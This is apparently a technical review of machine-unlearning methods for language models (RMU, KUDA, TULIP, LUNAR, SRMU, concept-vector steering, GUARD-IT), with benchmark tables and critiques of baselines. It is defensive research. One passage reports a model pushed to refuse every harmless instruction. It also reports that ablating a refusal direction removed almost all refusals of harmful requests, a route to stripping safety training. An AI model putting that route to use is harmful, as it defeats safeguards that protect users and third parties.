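
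A second term penalises drift in retain-set activations, as in RMU, but without a retain weight α. KUDA protects the retain set mainly by editing each weight update before applying it. If retain texts activated only the first two of three neurons, changing the third neuron's output weights would not affect those texts. Real texts activate almost every neuron to some extent, so KUDA finds combinations of neurons that the retain texts hardly activate, and discards the part of the update that affects any others. A threshold τ sets how weakly the retain texts must activate a combination for KUDA to keep the part of the update that affects it.

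Measuring the model removes the search over layers, but the developer still has to tune τ and β. In the recommended procedure, the developer fixes β at 0.1, lowers τ until forgetting starts to fail, goes back to a slightly larger τ, and then tries β at 0.1, 1 and 2. The resulting settings differ between models.

On WMDP, the results were as follows, in percent:

| Model | Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
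|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 63.8 | 43.8 | 58.1 |
| | RMU | 29.2 | 27.9 | 56.9 |
| | KUDA | 29.9 | 26.8 | 57.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 59.6 | 41.9 | 63.3 |
| | RMU | 30.0 | 26.3 | 58.3 |
| | KUDA | 29.2 | 25.0 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 74.2 | 45.1 | 73.0 |
| | RMU | 36.5 | 34.4 | 60.0 |
| | KUDA | 28.4 | 26.2 | 68.9 |

KUDA and RMU are practically tied on Zephyr, but KUDA is well ahead on Qwen3. The paper attributes this gap to differences in Qwen3's architecture, though poor tuning of RMU could also explain it. The researchers took the settings for rival methods from published papers, and the original RMU paper has none for Qwen3. They describe a search for better RMU settings only on a different benchmark.

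KUDA's ablations suggest that its advantage comes mainly from using its new loss and the projection together, rather than from its choice of layers. The ablations combined RMU's and KUDA's losses with either a conventional retain weight or the projection, using retain texts close to the forget set. All four combinations brought average WMDP accuracy to between 27% and 29%. With the conventional weight, MMLU accuracy was 51.9% for RMU's loss and 52.5% for KUDA's. With the projection, it was 51.2% for RMU's loss and 55.5% for KUDA's (another table in the paper gives 54.5%).

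KUDA also scores lower on the data to be forgotten than a model that never saw it. MUSE, a benchmark built from Harry Potter books and BBC news, includes reference models that weren't trained on the forget set. On questions about the news articles to be forgotten, the original model scored 63.4, the reference model 33.3 and KUDA 0.3. On TOFU's 5% split, the replies of the oracle, which also never saw the forget set, contained 39.9% of the correct answer's wording, compared with 8.6% for KUDA. These figures contradict the paper's conclusion that KUDA removed the data completely and left a model that behaves as though it had never seen it, since such a model would overlap far more with the correct answers. KUDA did preserve the knowledge it was meant to keep, with a TOFU utility score of 75.6 against 75.9 for the original model.

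### Does tracing predict where to edit?

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroUnlearn*, had the same problem with a different kind of method. They calculate new output weights for the feed-forward parts instead of training them step by step. When the edited model processes the subject of a forgotten fact, these weights should produce the vector for an end-of-text marker, with no component along the direction of the old output.

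They traced three models with the 1,000 prompts that KUDA used. The effect at the last token of the subject ("Needle" in the example) often peaked in the lowest layers, and editing those layers seriously harmed the models' general abilities. For the two Llama models, they switched to the layers where the effect peaked at the last token of the prompt ("in").

The edits still weren't very precise. Removing 1,000 facts from Llama-3.2-3B with a gradient-based variant of the method lowered the average probability of the original answers from 22.1% to zero, and from 19.6% to 5.1% for rephrased questions. But the score on neighbouring facts that the model should have kept also fell, from 20.6 to 12.4. On a second set of questions, the probability of the original answers fell only from 33.8% to 25.3%.

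Testing tracing directly would require training at every layer and comparing each result with that layer's score. Fang and colleagues came closest by testing a handful of windows, and the highest-scoring window did badly. Lin and colleagues also found harm at the peak layers. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that the highest score doesn't identify the best layer to edit. The scores may still be useful, since windows in the middle and deep layers also failed to remove the knowledge.

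The mismatch makes sense because restoring an early feed-forward output undoes some of the noise before the later layers run, and those layers can then retrieve the fact as usual. The early layer may only have helped the model to recognise the Space Needle. Kim and colleagues similarly object that the repaired model already contains the fact, so a successful repair doesn't show that the fact was in the restored activation.

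Tracing also doesn't measure what else a layer does. A layer that helps the model recognise every subject will score highly for every fact, and changing it will damage all of them.

### Telling two behaviours apart

Another approach is to compare activations for wanted and unwanted behaviour and look for a layer where they differ. This is easy to measure by training a classifier on each layer's activations, but a layer that separates the two well doesn't necessarily influence the behaviour.

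In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) try to train a model so that it can no longer adopt a certain persona, or manner, such as sycophancy, even on request. For each persona, they write one set of instructions that asks for it and another that asks for a better counterpart, then ask the model the same questions under both. Because the two sets are worded differently, a classifier could tell the resulting activations apart at a layer that reflects only the wording and has little effect on the reply.

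A causal test changes the activation at a layer and checks whether the behaviour changes. The persona researchers choose their layer this way, using 30 questions that don't appear in the final test and instruction wordings that don't appear in the training responses. They then train the activation just before the reply begins. One part of the loss lowers that activation's component along the persona's direction to a limit set by the counterpart, and another part matches the rest of the activation to the counterpart's.

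This kind of test is closer to unlearning than causal tracing is, because it disturbs a working model, as unlearning does, whereas tracing repairs a damaged one. It still needs a measure of damage, because choosing a layer only by the drop in unwanted behaviour could select one where the perturbation breaks the model. In a comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, RMU scored 75 out of 100 for suppressing an impolite persona, but its replies scored only 1 out of 100 for quality. That quality score averages replies to both kinds of instruction, so the replies to the polite instructions must have been poor too. NPO raised the suppression score only from 5.3 to 8.5, even though the model reproduced much less of the original wording.

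### Where each answer forms

TULIP does not assume that one layer suits the whole forget set. Kim and colleagues based it on the TOFU experiment in which an oracle predicted 61% of the forget-set answer tokens unaided, and 100% after receiving an activation from a model that had learned the answers. Because the oracle was not trained on the forgotten authors, the missing fact must come from the inserted activation, which avoids the weakness of causal tracing.

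For each answer token, they repeat the graft at every layer. The boundary is the earliest layer at which the graft produces the correct token and continues to do so at every later layer:

$$\ell^{*}(x) = \min\left\{\ell : \text{the oracle's top token is } t \text{ when given } h_k(x)\text{, for all } k \ge \ell\right\}$$

Here x is the question plus the answer so far, t is the next answer token, and $h_k(x)$ is the activation after layer k in the model that can produce the answer. If the graft works at layer 14, fails at 15 and 16, and works from 17 onwards, the boundary is 17. Layers up to the boundary form the answer, and later layers convert it into output.

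The boundary varied widely among the tokens that the oracle got wrong by itself. Kim and colleagues conclude that unlearning should disrupt the formation of an answer but not the readout, and so should act at a different layer for each input.

There is a good argument for sparing the readout layers, because the oracle can read out the answer without storing the fact. The argument against a fixed layer is weaker. If RMU replaced every activation at layer 7 with the same vector, no later layer could form an answer that depends on the question. A fixed layer below most of the boundaries could therefore work for all of those, if the disturbance removes enough information.

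### The logit lens and TULIP's loss

A developer who needs to unlearn something normally has no oracle, so TULIP estimates the boundary with the logit lens. This technique, which a blogger called nostalgebraist described in 2020, takes an activation from an intermediate layer and treats it as if it came from the last one. It applies the final rescaling φ and the matrix W that produces the token scores, and finds the token with the highest score:

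$$\hat t_\ell = \arg\max_v\,\big[W\,\phi(h_\ell)\big]_v$$

TULIP applies the model's final matrix at each layer to get a token, then uses the earliest layer from which that token stays correct through the last layer. Applying the matrix is the only extra computation.

To test the estimate, Kim and colleagues used the oracle to label activations as before or after the true boundary, then checked how well the correct token's score separated the two groups. The logit lens separated them better than two alternatives that require training, one of which took about 14 GPU-hours to fit. Kim and colleagues suspect that trained lenses learn to predict the answer before the model has computed it. The test evaluated only the correct token's score, not the rule that TULIP uses to pick a layer.

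The rule also gives no layer for a token that the model fails to predict at its final layer. Such tokens should be rare on TOFU, where the model has learned the answers almost perfectly. On the biology articles in WMDP's forget set, a model will often fail to predict the next token, and the paper doesn't describe how training treats those cases.

At the estimated boundary $\hat\ell$, TULIP minimises the squared cosine between the rescaled activation and $w_t$, the row of W that gives the score of the correct token:

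$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\cos\big(\phi(h_{\hat\ell}),\,w_t\big)^2\right]$$

If the rescaled activation is (1, 2, 2) and $w_t$ is (0, 0, 1), the cosine is 2/3 and the loss is 0.44. Setting the third entry of the activation to 0 lowers the loss to zero and leaves the other two unchanged. RMU would move all three entries toward its target.

The retain loss covers every layer because a layer that forms one answer may help to read out another. The developer tunes only the weight of the forget loss relative to the retain loss.

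The loss applies to every token of a forget-set answer, including the 61% that the oracle also predicts correctly. Pushing the model away from ordinary words such as "author" doesn't bring it closer to the oracle, so the retain loss has to counteract that push. TULIP removes only what the lens can detect, so information encoded in other directions stays in the activation, where a trained decoder might still find it.

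### TULIP's results on invented facts

The table shows forget quality on TOFU followed by model utility, averaged over three runs. Utility here is the average overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, which differs from TOFU's original utility score.

| Model | Method | 1% split | 5% split | 10% split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | RMU | 0.54 / 0.94 | 0.14 / 0.94 | 0.04 / 0.94 |
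| | LUNAR | 0.62 / 0.86 | 0.54 / 0.84 | 0.16 / 0.87 |
| | TULIP | 0.97 / 0.95 | 0.89 / 0.94 | 0.72 / 0.94 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RMU | 0.10 / 0.83 | 0.39 / 0.82 | 0.10 / 0.87 |
| | LUNAR | 0.64 / 0.79 | 0.20 / 0.71 | 0.37 / 0.76 |
| | TULIP | 0.77 / 0.88 | 0.42 / 0.80 | 0.16 / 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | RMU | 0.09 / 0.71 | 0.36 / 0.73 | 0.03 / 0.74 |
| | LUNAR | 0.44 / 0.63 | 0.00 / 0.68 | 0.11 / 0.55 |
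| | TULIP | 0.75 / 0.81 | 0.49 / 0.88 | 0.51 / 0.81 |

The results are strong for the 8B model, where forget quality stays high on the larger splits and utility doesn't drop. On the 3B model, TULIP barely beats RMU on the 5% and 10% splits, and LUNAR forgets more on the 10% split. On PISTOL, a set of questions about invented contracts, TULIP's forget quality is between 0.75 and 0.80 on three models, compared with 0.01 to 0.23 for RMU.

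TULIP's answers can also resemble the oracle's. When the question asked for the Karachi-born geology author whose name RMU had revealed, the answer from both TULIP and the oracle was Anaya Jehangir.

When Kim and colleagues also reworded the forget-set questions, TULIP's forget quality on the 8B model and the 5% split fell only from 0.89 to 0.81, while NPO's fell from 0.24 to 0.06. They then quantized the models, storing each weight with fewer bits. This rounding can undo small weight changes and restore forgotten knowledge. TULIP scored 0.92 at 8 bits but 0.30 at 4 bits, below both RMU (0.35) and LUNAR (0.45). The researchers think TULIP's weight changes may be too small to survive coarse rounding. In KUDA's tests on Zephyr, 4-bit rounding changed biology accuracy only from 29.9% to 29.3%, but MMLU fell by 2.3 points.

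### Do other methods benefit from TULIP's layers?

If TULIP's gains come from choosing a layer for each input, other losses should also work better when applied at the layers it chooses. Kim and colleagues tested this on the 5% split with the 8B model and a single seed. RMU's forget quality rose from 0.088 to 0.394, and its utility fell from 0.942 to 0.937.

The increase is smaller than it looks. Forget quality is a p-value that depends on the largest gap between two curves, one for the unlearned model and one for the oracle. Each curve shows the share of questions with a truth ratio below a given value. With 200 questions, the standard formula for the test gives a gap of 12.5 percentage points for a p-value of 0.088 and 9 points for 0.394, a difference of seven questions. TULIP's own score with this seed, 0.997, corresponds to a gap of 4 points.

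RMU's p-value also changes a lot for reasons unrelated to the choice of layer. Quantizing the RMU model to 8 bits raised its average forget quality from 0.14 to 0.50, a larger increase than TULIP's layers produced.

The comparison also changes both the range of available layers and whether the layer varies between inputs. Kim and colleagues had searched only layers 5 to 14 for RMU's fixed layer on TOFU, whereas TULIP can use any layer in the model. RMU might have gained as much from a fixed layer above layer 14. Testing those later layers with several seeds would show whether varying the layer between inputs matters.

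The evidence is better for output-level methods. Utility rose from 0.80 to 0.94 for gradient difference, from 0.86 to 0.95 for NPO and from 0.88 to 0.94 for SimNPO, a variant of NPO. Chance is unlikely to explain three similar improvements, even with one seed. These results support the advice to leave the readout layers alone.

### The weak RMU baseline on WMDP

On WMDP, Kim and colleagues report that TULIP forgets more than any of its rivals on Zephyr. Runs of RMU from other papers don't support this for biology:

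| Source | Method | Retain texts | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The WMDP Benchmark* | RMU | General | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 |
| Dang and colleagues | RMU | General | 28.8 | 28.8 | 56.8 |
| Fang and colleagues | RMU | General | 29.2 | 27.9 | 56.9 |
| Fang and colleagues | RMU | Close to forget set | 33.2 | 26.6 | 51.9 |
| Kim and colleagues | RMU | Close to forget set | 45.2 | 34.9 | 51.2 and 57.8 |
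| Kim and colleagues | TULIP | Close to forget set | 37.0 | 26.7 | 52.8 and 58.5 |

The last two rows have two MMLU scores because Kim and colleagues evaluated biology and cybersecurity unlearning separately. Each of the other rows shows a single model after it unlearned both subjects.

The retain texts explain some of the difference. Kim and colleagues used texts on the same subjects as the forget set, which makes unlearning harder. But Fang and colleagues tuned RMU with similar texts, and it still reached 33.2% on biology, nearly 4 points lower than TULIP. Its MMLU score was also about 1 point lower. The two sets of retain texts may differ, so this comparison is approximate.

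A more serious problem is that the search for RMU's settings covered only layers 20 to 25, with c between 2 and 7 and α at 1. It left out layers 3 to 10, the only layers where Dang and colleagues found that RMU worked on Zephyr with c at 6.5, although their α was much higher.

The training was also short. One pass through 1,000 cybersecurity texts in batches of 16 takes about 62 updates, and one pass through the 5,000 biology texts takes about 312. Dang and colleagues used 500 updates at five times the learning rate. TULIP had the same short schedule and still brought cybersecurity accuracy close to chance, so it may need less training. Its cybersecurity result is as good as any in the table, but a well-tuned RMU does better on biology.

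### Late layers or early ones

The best depth also seems to differ between the two methods. When Kim and colleagues applied TULIP's loss at one fixed layer for all of TOFU's 5% split, forget quality peaked near the second-to-last layer. On WMDP, RMU's best layers are usually early.

The losses probably explain much of this. TULIP removes the part of an activation that points toward one token's output vector. In an early layer that part hardly exists, and later layers can still add it. Kim and colleagues saw this effect when they moved the loss to layers before each input's boundary, which lowered forget quality. RMU tries to overwrite the whole activation, which leaves later layers little information to build the answer from, so it can act before the answer has formed. It fails at later layers for a separate reason, which is that c is fixed.

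The best layer might also depend on how the model learned the facts. A model learns about TOFU's invented authors in a short round of fine-tuning, but it learns biology during pretraining, and the two kinds of knowledge could end up at different depths. The competition entry by Dosajh and Sanghi, where late layers worked best for invented biographies, is weak evidence for this. The traces by Fang and colleagues are evidence against it. Their Harry Potter and BBC models had learned those texts through fine-tuning, and the high scores were still in the early layers, as they were for general facts.

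Some of these findings may be compatible because they involve different tokens. Lin and colleagues found the early peak at the last token of the subject, but looking at the last token of the prompt led them to other layers. TULIP measures only the position where the model is about to produce the next token, so it is likely to find late layers. RMU disturbs every token, including the subject's. A model could retrieve a fact about an author in its early layers, at the author's name, and turn it into the next word of the answer in much later layers.

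No one has separated these explanations. Doing so would require applying both TULIP's loss and Adaptive RMU at every layer of the same model, to both kinds of knowledge. If the losses are responsible, each method's best layer should be the same for both kinds. If the origin of the facts is responsible, both methods should work best at later layers for the fine-tuned facts than for the others.

### What measuring first saves

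Fang and colleagues report that causal tracing of Zephyr took 2 hours and 10 minutes on two GPUs. Ten passes of RMU through the forget set took 55 minutes on the same hardware. If one pass is enough, as it was for KUDA, then tracing takes about as long as 24 RMU runs, and a sweep of all 29 layers takes about 2 hours and 40 minutes.

Suppose tracing narrows the search to the ten highest-scoring layers. For one forget set, tracing plus ten runs takes as long as 34 runs, compared with 29 for the full sweep. For two forget sets, the traces can be reused, so the total is 44 runs compared with 58. These figures exclude evaluation, which adds time to every run, so including it would favour tracing somewhat. Tracing is worth doing if a developer expects to unlearn several things from the same model, as long as the search covers the whole high-scoring region and not just its peak.

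The logit lens takes far less computation, and TULIP needs no search over layers. TULIP is the better-supported choice for a list of specific questions and answers that the model has memorized. A developer who uses it should also test its loss at a few fixed layers near the end of the model, with several seeds, because the evidence that choosing layers per input works better comes from a single run. For a whole domain such as biology, a short sweep of RMU over the early layers is better supported.

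## Other target vectors, and perturbation without retraining

RMU's random directions all lie in one narrow cone, so the results so far don't show what happens when a developer chooses the direction deliberately. A chosen direction could represent what the model should do instead of answering, such as refusing. A developer can also perturb the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights, which avoids the training runs that make searching over layers and strengths slow.

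### Pushing toward a concept

In *Beyond forgetting*, Huu-Tien, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) chose directions that represent concepts such as truthfulness, positive sentiment or refusal. They started from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes a concept as a direction, so that moving an activation along it strengthens the concept. To find a truth direction, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish the target layer's activations for true answers from those for false answers. The answers came from half of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, are the concept vector v.

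They then replaced RMU's target c·u with one of two others and kept the retain loss:

$$\text{RAd target} = h_\ell^{\text{frozen}} + c\,v \qquad\qquad \text{RAb target} = h_\ell^{\text{frozen}} - c\,(h_\ell^{\text{frozen}}\cdot v)\,v$$

RAd (representational addition) adds the concept to the original activation. RAb (representational ablation) is meant to remove the concept, and when c = 1 it removes exactly the activation's component along v.

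In the running example, where the activation is (1, 2, 2), let v be (0.6, 0.8, 0). With c at 6.5, RAd's target is (4.9, 7.2, 2). RAd thus trains directly for the shortcut that RMU training may take. The forget loss can therefore reach zero while the part of the activation at right angles to v stays unchanged. Huu-Tien and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may mask knowledge rather than erase it.

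With c = 1, RAb gives (−0.32, 0.24, 2), but the truth experiments used c = 50 on Zephyr and c = 60 on Mistral. At c = 50, the target in this example would be (−65, −86, 2), which is 36 times as long as the original activation. The effect is less extreme for real activations, because a much smaller share of their length lies along any one concept, but these runs still reversed and magnified the component along the concept instead of just removing it.

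The table gives percent accuracy with layer 7 as the target. The TruthfulQA column covers questions with a single correct choice, and the WMDP column is the average of the biology and cybersecurity accuracies.

| Model | Method | TruthfulQA | MMLU | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 39.0 | 58.4 | 54.4 |
| | RAd, random vector | 38.4 | 55.9 | 25.6 |
| | RAd, truth vector | 44.9 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
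| | RAb, random vector | 38.6 | 57.7 | 50.2 |
| | RAb, truth vector | 26.1 | 52.0 | 32.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 28.2 | 59.6 | 55.7 |
| | RAd, random vector | 28.6 | 53.6 | 25.5 |
| | RAd, truth vector | 34.1 | 53.0 | 25.0 |
| | RAb, random vector | 28.4 | 58.7 | 51.1 |
| | RAb, truth vector | 24.1 | 50.2 | 29.7 |

RAd forgets about as much with the truth vector as with a random one, and the truth vector raises TruthfulQA scores by about 6 points on both models. Plain RMU also works with the truth vector as its target. On Zephyr, its WMDP average was 24.9%, compared with 26.5% for a random vector, though MMLU fell 1.5 points further. A classifier's weights are normally a mix of positive and negative numbers, so the truth vector almost certainly lies outside RMU's cone. This result is therefore better evidence that forgetting doesn't depend much on direction than a result from a new random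 seed would be.

Huu-Tien and colleagues say that RAb fails with a random vector because it removes components unrelated to any concept. A weak perturbation would also explain the failure. A uniformly random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any given activation, so even at c = 50 RAb would move the activation by only about 0.8 of its length.

The TruthfulQA gain also suggests a problem, because the perturbation must be leaking into ordinary questions. The test has little to do with pathogens or hacking, so the score would hardly have moved if the trained layers added v only on hazardous text. In an extreme case, RAd with the refusal vector made Llama-3-8B give a refusal phrase in response to 100% of harmless instructions, up from 3.8%. MMLU fell only from 63.8% to 62.5%, because the evaluator compares only the scores of the four answer letters, so refusals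 don't count. RAb with the same vector cut refusals of harmful instructions from 98.1% to 1.9%, so someone could use unlearning to remove a model's safety training.

Other vectors improved the models' abilities. A vector representing the task "give the capital of this country" raised Zephyr's accuracy from 24.6% to 69.0% on prompts that named a country without stating the task. On Qwen2.5-7B, a vector taken from prompts with five worked examples raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 10.1% to 47.2% when the prompts contained no examples. However, the model's MMLU score fell by 13 points and its WMDP score was still 41.6%, so this run hardly counts as successful unlearning.

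The concept effect weakens with depth. On Zephyr, the truth vector added 5.9 points on TruthfulQA at layer 7 and 3.0 at layer 15, but lowered the score by 0.6 at layer 30. The chosen c rose from 14 to 35 to 2,600 across these layers, as one would expect if later activations have larger norms.

Huu-Tien and colleagues also tried adding the truth vector to every input at run time, without training. TruthfulQA scores improved, but WMDP and MMLU scores either stayed the same or fell together. So adding the vector doesn't cause unlearning by itself, and the model has to be trained when to add it.

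### Pushing toward a refusal

An RMU model tends to answer hazardous questions with gibberish. LUNAR is meant to make the model say, in normal sentences, that it can't answer. Its developers use reference prompts that the model already fails to answer, such as questions about fictitious entities, and move forget-set activations into the region where those prompts' activations lie. The target can be written as

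$$h_\ell^{\text{frozen}} + \left(\bar h_\ell^{\text{reference}} - \bar h_\ell^{\text{forget}}\right)$$

where the bars stand for averages over the two sets of prompts. The difference between the averages has a length of its own, so this form has no coefficient c to tune. LUNAR still has to train a projection that makes the move, and, as Zhai, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nullify*, only a penalty in the loss protects the retain set.

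LUNAR uses the layer at which the redirection best elicits refusals. This is a causal test of the behaviour the developer wants, and it takes much less compute than an unlearning run for each layer. But redirection at a layer that produces refusals to forget-set questions could also produce refusals to other questions, which the test doesn't measure. That may be one reason why LUNAR kept less utility than RMU in the TOFU tests by Kim and colleagues.

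LUNAR suits a developer who wants the model to decline openly, but it is a poor fit if the model should behave as if it had never seen the data, because TOFU's oracle, which was never trained on that data, doesn't decline.

### Perturbing some entries more than others

SRMU, the method in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, tries to perturb only the entries of an activation that carry the unwanted knowledge. It averages the activations on forget texts and on retain texts, compares the averages entry by entry, and gives each entry an importance score:

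$$m = \log\left(1+\frac{\bar h^{\text{forget}}}{\bar h^{\text{retain}}+\epsilon}\right), \qquad \text{target} = c\; b \odot \frac{m}{\max(m)}$$

Here b is a random list of +1s and −1s, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. An entry that is large on forget texts and small on retain texts gets a high score and a large target. The logarithm in the printed formula is undefined when the ratio is below −1, which can happen because activation entries can be negative. Taking absolute values first would avoid this.

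The formula also changes entries that the map marks as irrelevant. Suppose the importance scores for (1, 2, 2) are 1, 0.2 and 0 after scaling, b is (+1, −1, +1) and c is 6.5. The target is then (6.5, −1.3, 0), so the loss pulls the third entry from 2 down to 0, although its importance score is 0. Adding the perturbation to the original activation, as RAd does, would leave that entry at 2. In practice the pull toward zero may be weak. When the researchers set the whole target to zero, the WMDP average barely changed, which fits the earlier finding that RMU does not easily shrink activations.

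With Wikipedia as the retain set, SRMU did slightly better than RMU on Zephyr. Its WMDP average was 27.2%, compared with 28.4%, and the MMLU scores were 57.1% and 56.9%. These differences are too small to settle anything from one run. The paper's main claim concerns retain texts close to the forget set, where it reports that RMU and Adaptive RMU fail for structural reasons that no tuning could fix. The RMU run by Fang and colleagues contradicts this:

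| Source | Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* | RMU | 48.5 | 41.1 | 51.9 |
| | Adaptive RMU | 49.3 | 37.7 | 51.2 |
| | SRMU | 38.3 | 37.1 | 52.5 |
| Fang and colleagues | RMU | 33.2 | 26.6 | 51.9 |

Ordinary RMU caused more forgetting than SRMU in both domains and kept nearly the same MMLU score, though the two sets of retain texts may differ.

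The ablations suggest that the choice of signs contributes little. Replacing b with random numbers between 0 and 1 changed the WMDP average from 27.2% to 27.6% and MMLU from 57.1% to 56.7%. Removing the importance map lowered MMLU to 51.7%, but it also lowered WMDP to 25.0%. The map only shrinks the target, so removing it without reducing c makes the perturbation stronger, which would by itself lower both scores.

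It is hard to explain why MMLU collapsed to 28.8% when every entry of b was +1. A vector of random numbers between 0 and 1 points in nearly the same direction but did no such damage. The all-ones vector is longer than that one, but it is exactly as long as the vector of mixed +1s and −1s that worked. Repeating the run with other seeds and strengths would show whether the direction caused the collapse.

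### Whether the best objective depends on what is removed

A garbled answer may be acceptable when the question is about making a pathogen more transmissible, but not when the aim is to stop a model from being abusive, because the model should still reply without abuse. One loss therefore probably won't suit every purpose. RMU's very poor replies in the persona experiments illustrate this.

*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* tests the idea on toxic language. The researchers trained a classifier at each of several layers to recognise toxic text from the last token's activation. The classifier's weights at layer i give a toxicity direction $v_i$, and the forget loss removes the part of the activation along it:

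$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i}\left(h_i\cdot v_i\right)^2\right]$$

Each layer gets its own direction because the direction changes with depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, most pairs of directions from different layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5.

This loss reduced toxicity by 6% to 24% in four models when applied at nine layers, three each from the early, middle and late parts of the model. The loss designed for hazardous knowledge, a variant of RMU, reduced toxicity by only 2% to 3%.

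The toxicity loss also acts at many more layers, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. In the paper's ablation on Llama, the toxicity loss had little effect at one or two layers and tended to do better at three or more, so the number of layers could account for much of the gap. The researchers also didn't test the toxicity loss on hazardous knowledge, which they would need to do to show that each goal has its own best objective.

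Their RMU baseline is weak as well. They score each model by multiplying a forgetting score by MMLU accuracy, both corrected for chance. On hazardous knowledge, RMU on Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.29, the same as the original model. The accuracies Fang and colleagues reported for RMU on Llama-3.1-8B give a score of about 0.43. Because the baseline fails at the task RMU was designed for, its results on other tasks can't show much.

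The variant for hazardous knowledge compares directions with a cosine instead of a squared distance and adjusts the retain weight α during training to lower the total loss. For fixed model parameters, a smaller α always lowers this loss, so the rule tends to weaken the protection of the retain set. The variant did best on three of the models but scored zero on Llama, which means that MMLU accuracy had dropped to chance.

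The best objective probably depends on what a developer wants to remove, but the argument about what a good reply looks like supports this better than the toxicity experiment does.

### Acting on the prompt at run time

A developer who perturbs a model at run time has to decide which inputs to perturb. In 2024, Liu and colleagues introduced an early method, embedding-corrupted prompts (ECO), that uses a classifier to make this decision. If the classifier flags a prompt as being about forgotten material, the system corrupts the token vectors before they enter the first layer, so the developer doesn't have to choose a layer. Otherwise, the model runs as usual.

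Later methods still check the input but perturb the model's internal activations. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) compared several of them on TOFU. Their forgetting score runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means that less of the memorised material remains. ECO scored between 0.08 and 0.26. Two methods that only add text to the prompt scored at most 0.09. CAST, which steers activations when an input meets a condition, did well on some combinations of model and split and badly on others. GRUN, which trains both its gate and its edit, either damaged the model's output or, on Llama-3.1-8B, left the output fluent but removed almost none of the memorised material.

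These scores come from a paper that proposes a competing method. The measure also depends on the probability the model assigns to the original answer, so blocking an answer without making it improbable improves a system's score only slightly.

### A gate and a small rotation

GUARD-IT, the method that Turani and colleagues propose, prepares its vectors in advance. It turns each forget text into a vector with a small sentence encoder, a separate model that places texts on similar topics close together, and sorts the texts into clusters. It then runs the texts through the language model and stores the average activation of each cluster at the target layer, along with the average for the retain set. At run time:

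1. The encoder turns the user's question into a vector, and the gate computes its cosine with the centre of each cluster. Every cluster with a cosine of at least 0.55 counts as active. If none is active, the model runs unmodified.
2. GUARD-IT averages the stored activations of the active clusters to get a vector p.
3. It removes the part of p that points along the retain-set average r: $s = p - \frac{p\cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\,r$.
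4. It rescales s to the length of a typical activation, giving $\hat s$, and subtracts a fraction α of it from the activation. (This α is a steering strength, not RMU's retain weight.) It then restores the original length:

$$h' = \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{h-\alpha \hat s}{\lVert h-\alpha \hat s\rVert}$$

Suppose a question has cosines of 0.62, 0.57 and 0.31 with three clusters, so the first two are active. Let $\hat s$ be (1.8, 2.4, 0), which has length 3, and let α be 0.2. Subtracting $\alpha\hat s$ from the activation (1, 2, 2) gives (0.64, 1.52, 2), and rescaling that to the original length of 3 gives about (0.74, 1.76, 2.31). The new activation is about 9 degrees from the original.

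An α of 0.2 can turn an activation of typical length by at most about 12 degrees, and an α of 0.3, the highest value in the main TOFU experiments on Llama, by at most about 17. RAd with a random vector turned activations on WMDP by about 84 degrees. GUARD-IT can use smaller turns because its direction is specific to the topic, whereas a random vector has to overwhelm everything else in the activation. RMU also relies on making activations longer, which GUARD-IT avoids because changes in length can disturb later layers.

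Trying another layer or strength requires only an evaluation, because the model isn't retrained. Turani and colleagues varied both together, testing ten values of the strength α at each layer. Doing this for all 28 layers of Llama-3.2-3B would take 280 evaluations. Yang and colleagues measured 7 seconds for a single metric on this model, so the search would take about 33 minutes at that rate, compared with days for a full search by training. Preparing the vectors took between 1.3 and 10.6 minutes on one GPU.

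The best layers were about a quarter of the way up the model (layers 4, 7 and 8 in models with 16, 28 and 32 layers), and the main results use this rule. Tuning layer and strength jointly for the 8B model raised its combined score for forgetting and utility on the 1% split from 0.58 with the rule to 0.64. TULIP, by contrast, worked best near the end of the model on the same invented authors, which suggests that the best depth depends more on the method than on how the model learned the facts.

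On the 1% and 5% splits of TOFU, GUARD-IT's forgetting score was at least 0.53 on all three Llama models, and utility stayed within 0.01 of the original. Forget quality on the 1% split was 0.77 for the 1B model and 0.92 for the 3B model. On the 5% split, the test clearly distinguished GUARD-IT from the oracle (p = 0.0014 in one comparison). UNDIAL, a training method, had better combined scores on that split for the 3B and 8B models.

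On WMDP, GUARD-IT lowered Zephyr's cybersecurity accuracy from 43.1% to 26.5% and its MMLU score by less than a point. But it can also overshoot. On the BBC news articles in MUSE, a model using GUARD-IT scored 0.7 for knowledge of the forgotten articles, whereas a model never trained on them scored 33.1.

Both the gate and the rotation are necessary. When Turani and colleagues kept the gate but replaced the rotation with an instruction to refuse, the forgetting score fell from 0.68 to 0.13 on the 1% split. The answers also still appeared in the text, which had an overlap of 0.80 with the correct answers, compared with 0.50 under rotation. When they removed the gate and applied one vector to every input, the 1B model's utility fell to zero.

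Handling new unlearning requests also takes little compute. In a test with ten successive requests, GUARD-IT's combined score stayed constant, while eight of the sixteen runs with gradient-based methods ended at zero. Rounding the weights to 4 or 8 bits also does little harm, because GUARD-IT computes its vectors from the rounded model.

### Steering that vanishes on retained questions

Zhai and colleagues replace the separate gate with linear algebra. Their method, Nullify, reads the activation $h_*$ at the last token of the prompt, multiplies it by a matrix M, and adds the result to the activation at every token of the prompt:

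$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha\, M h_*$$

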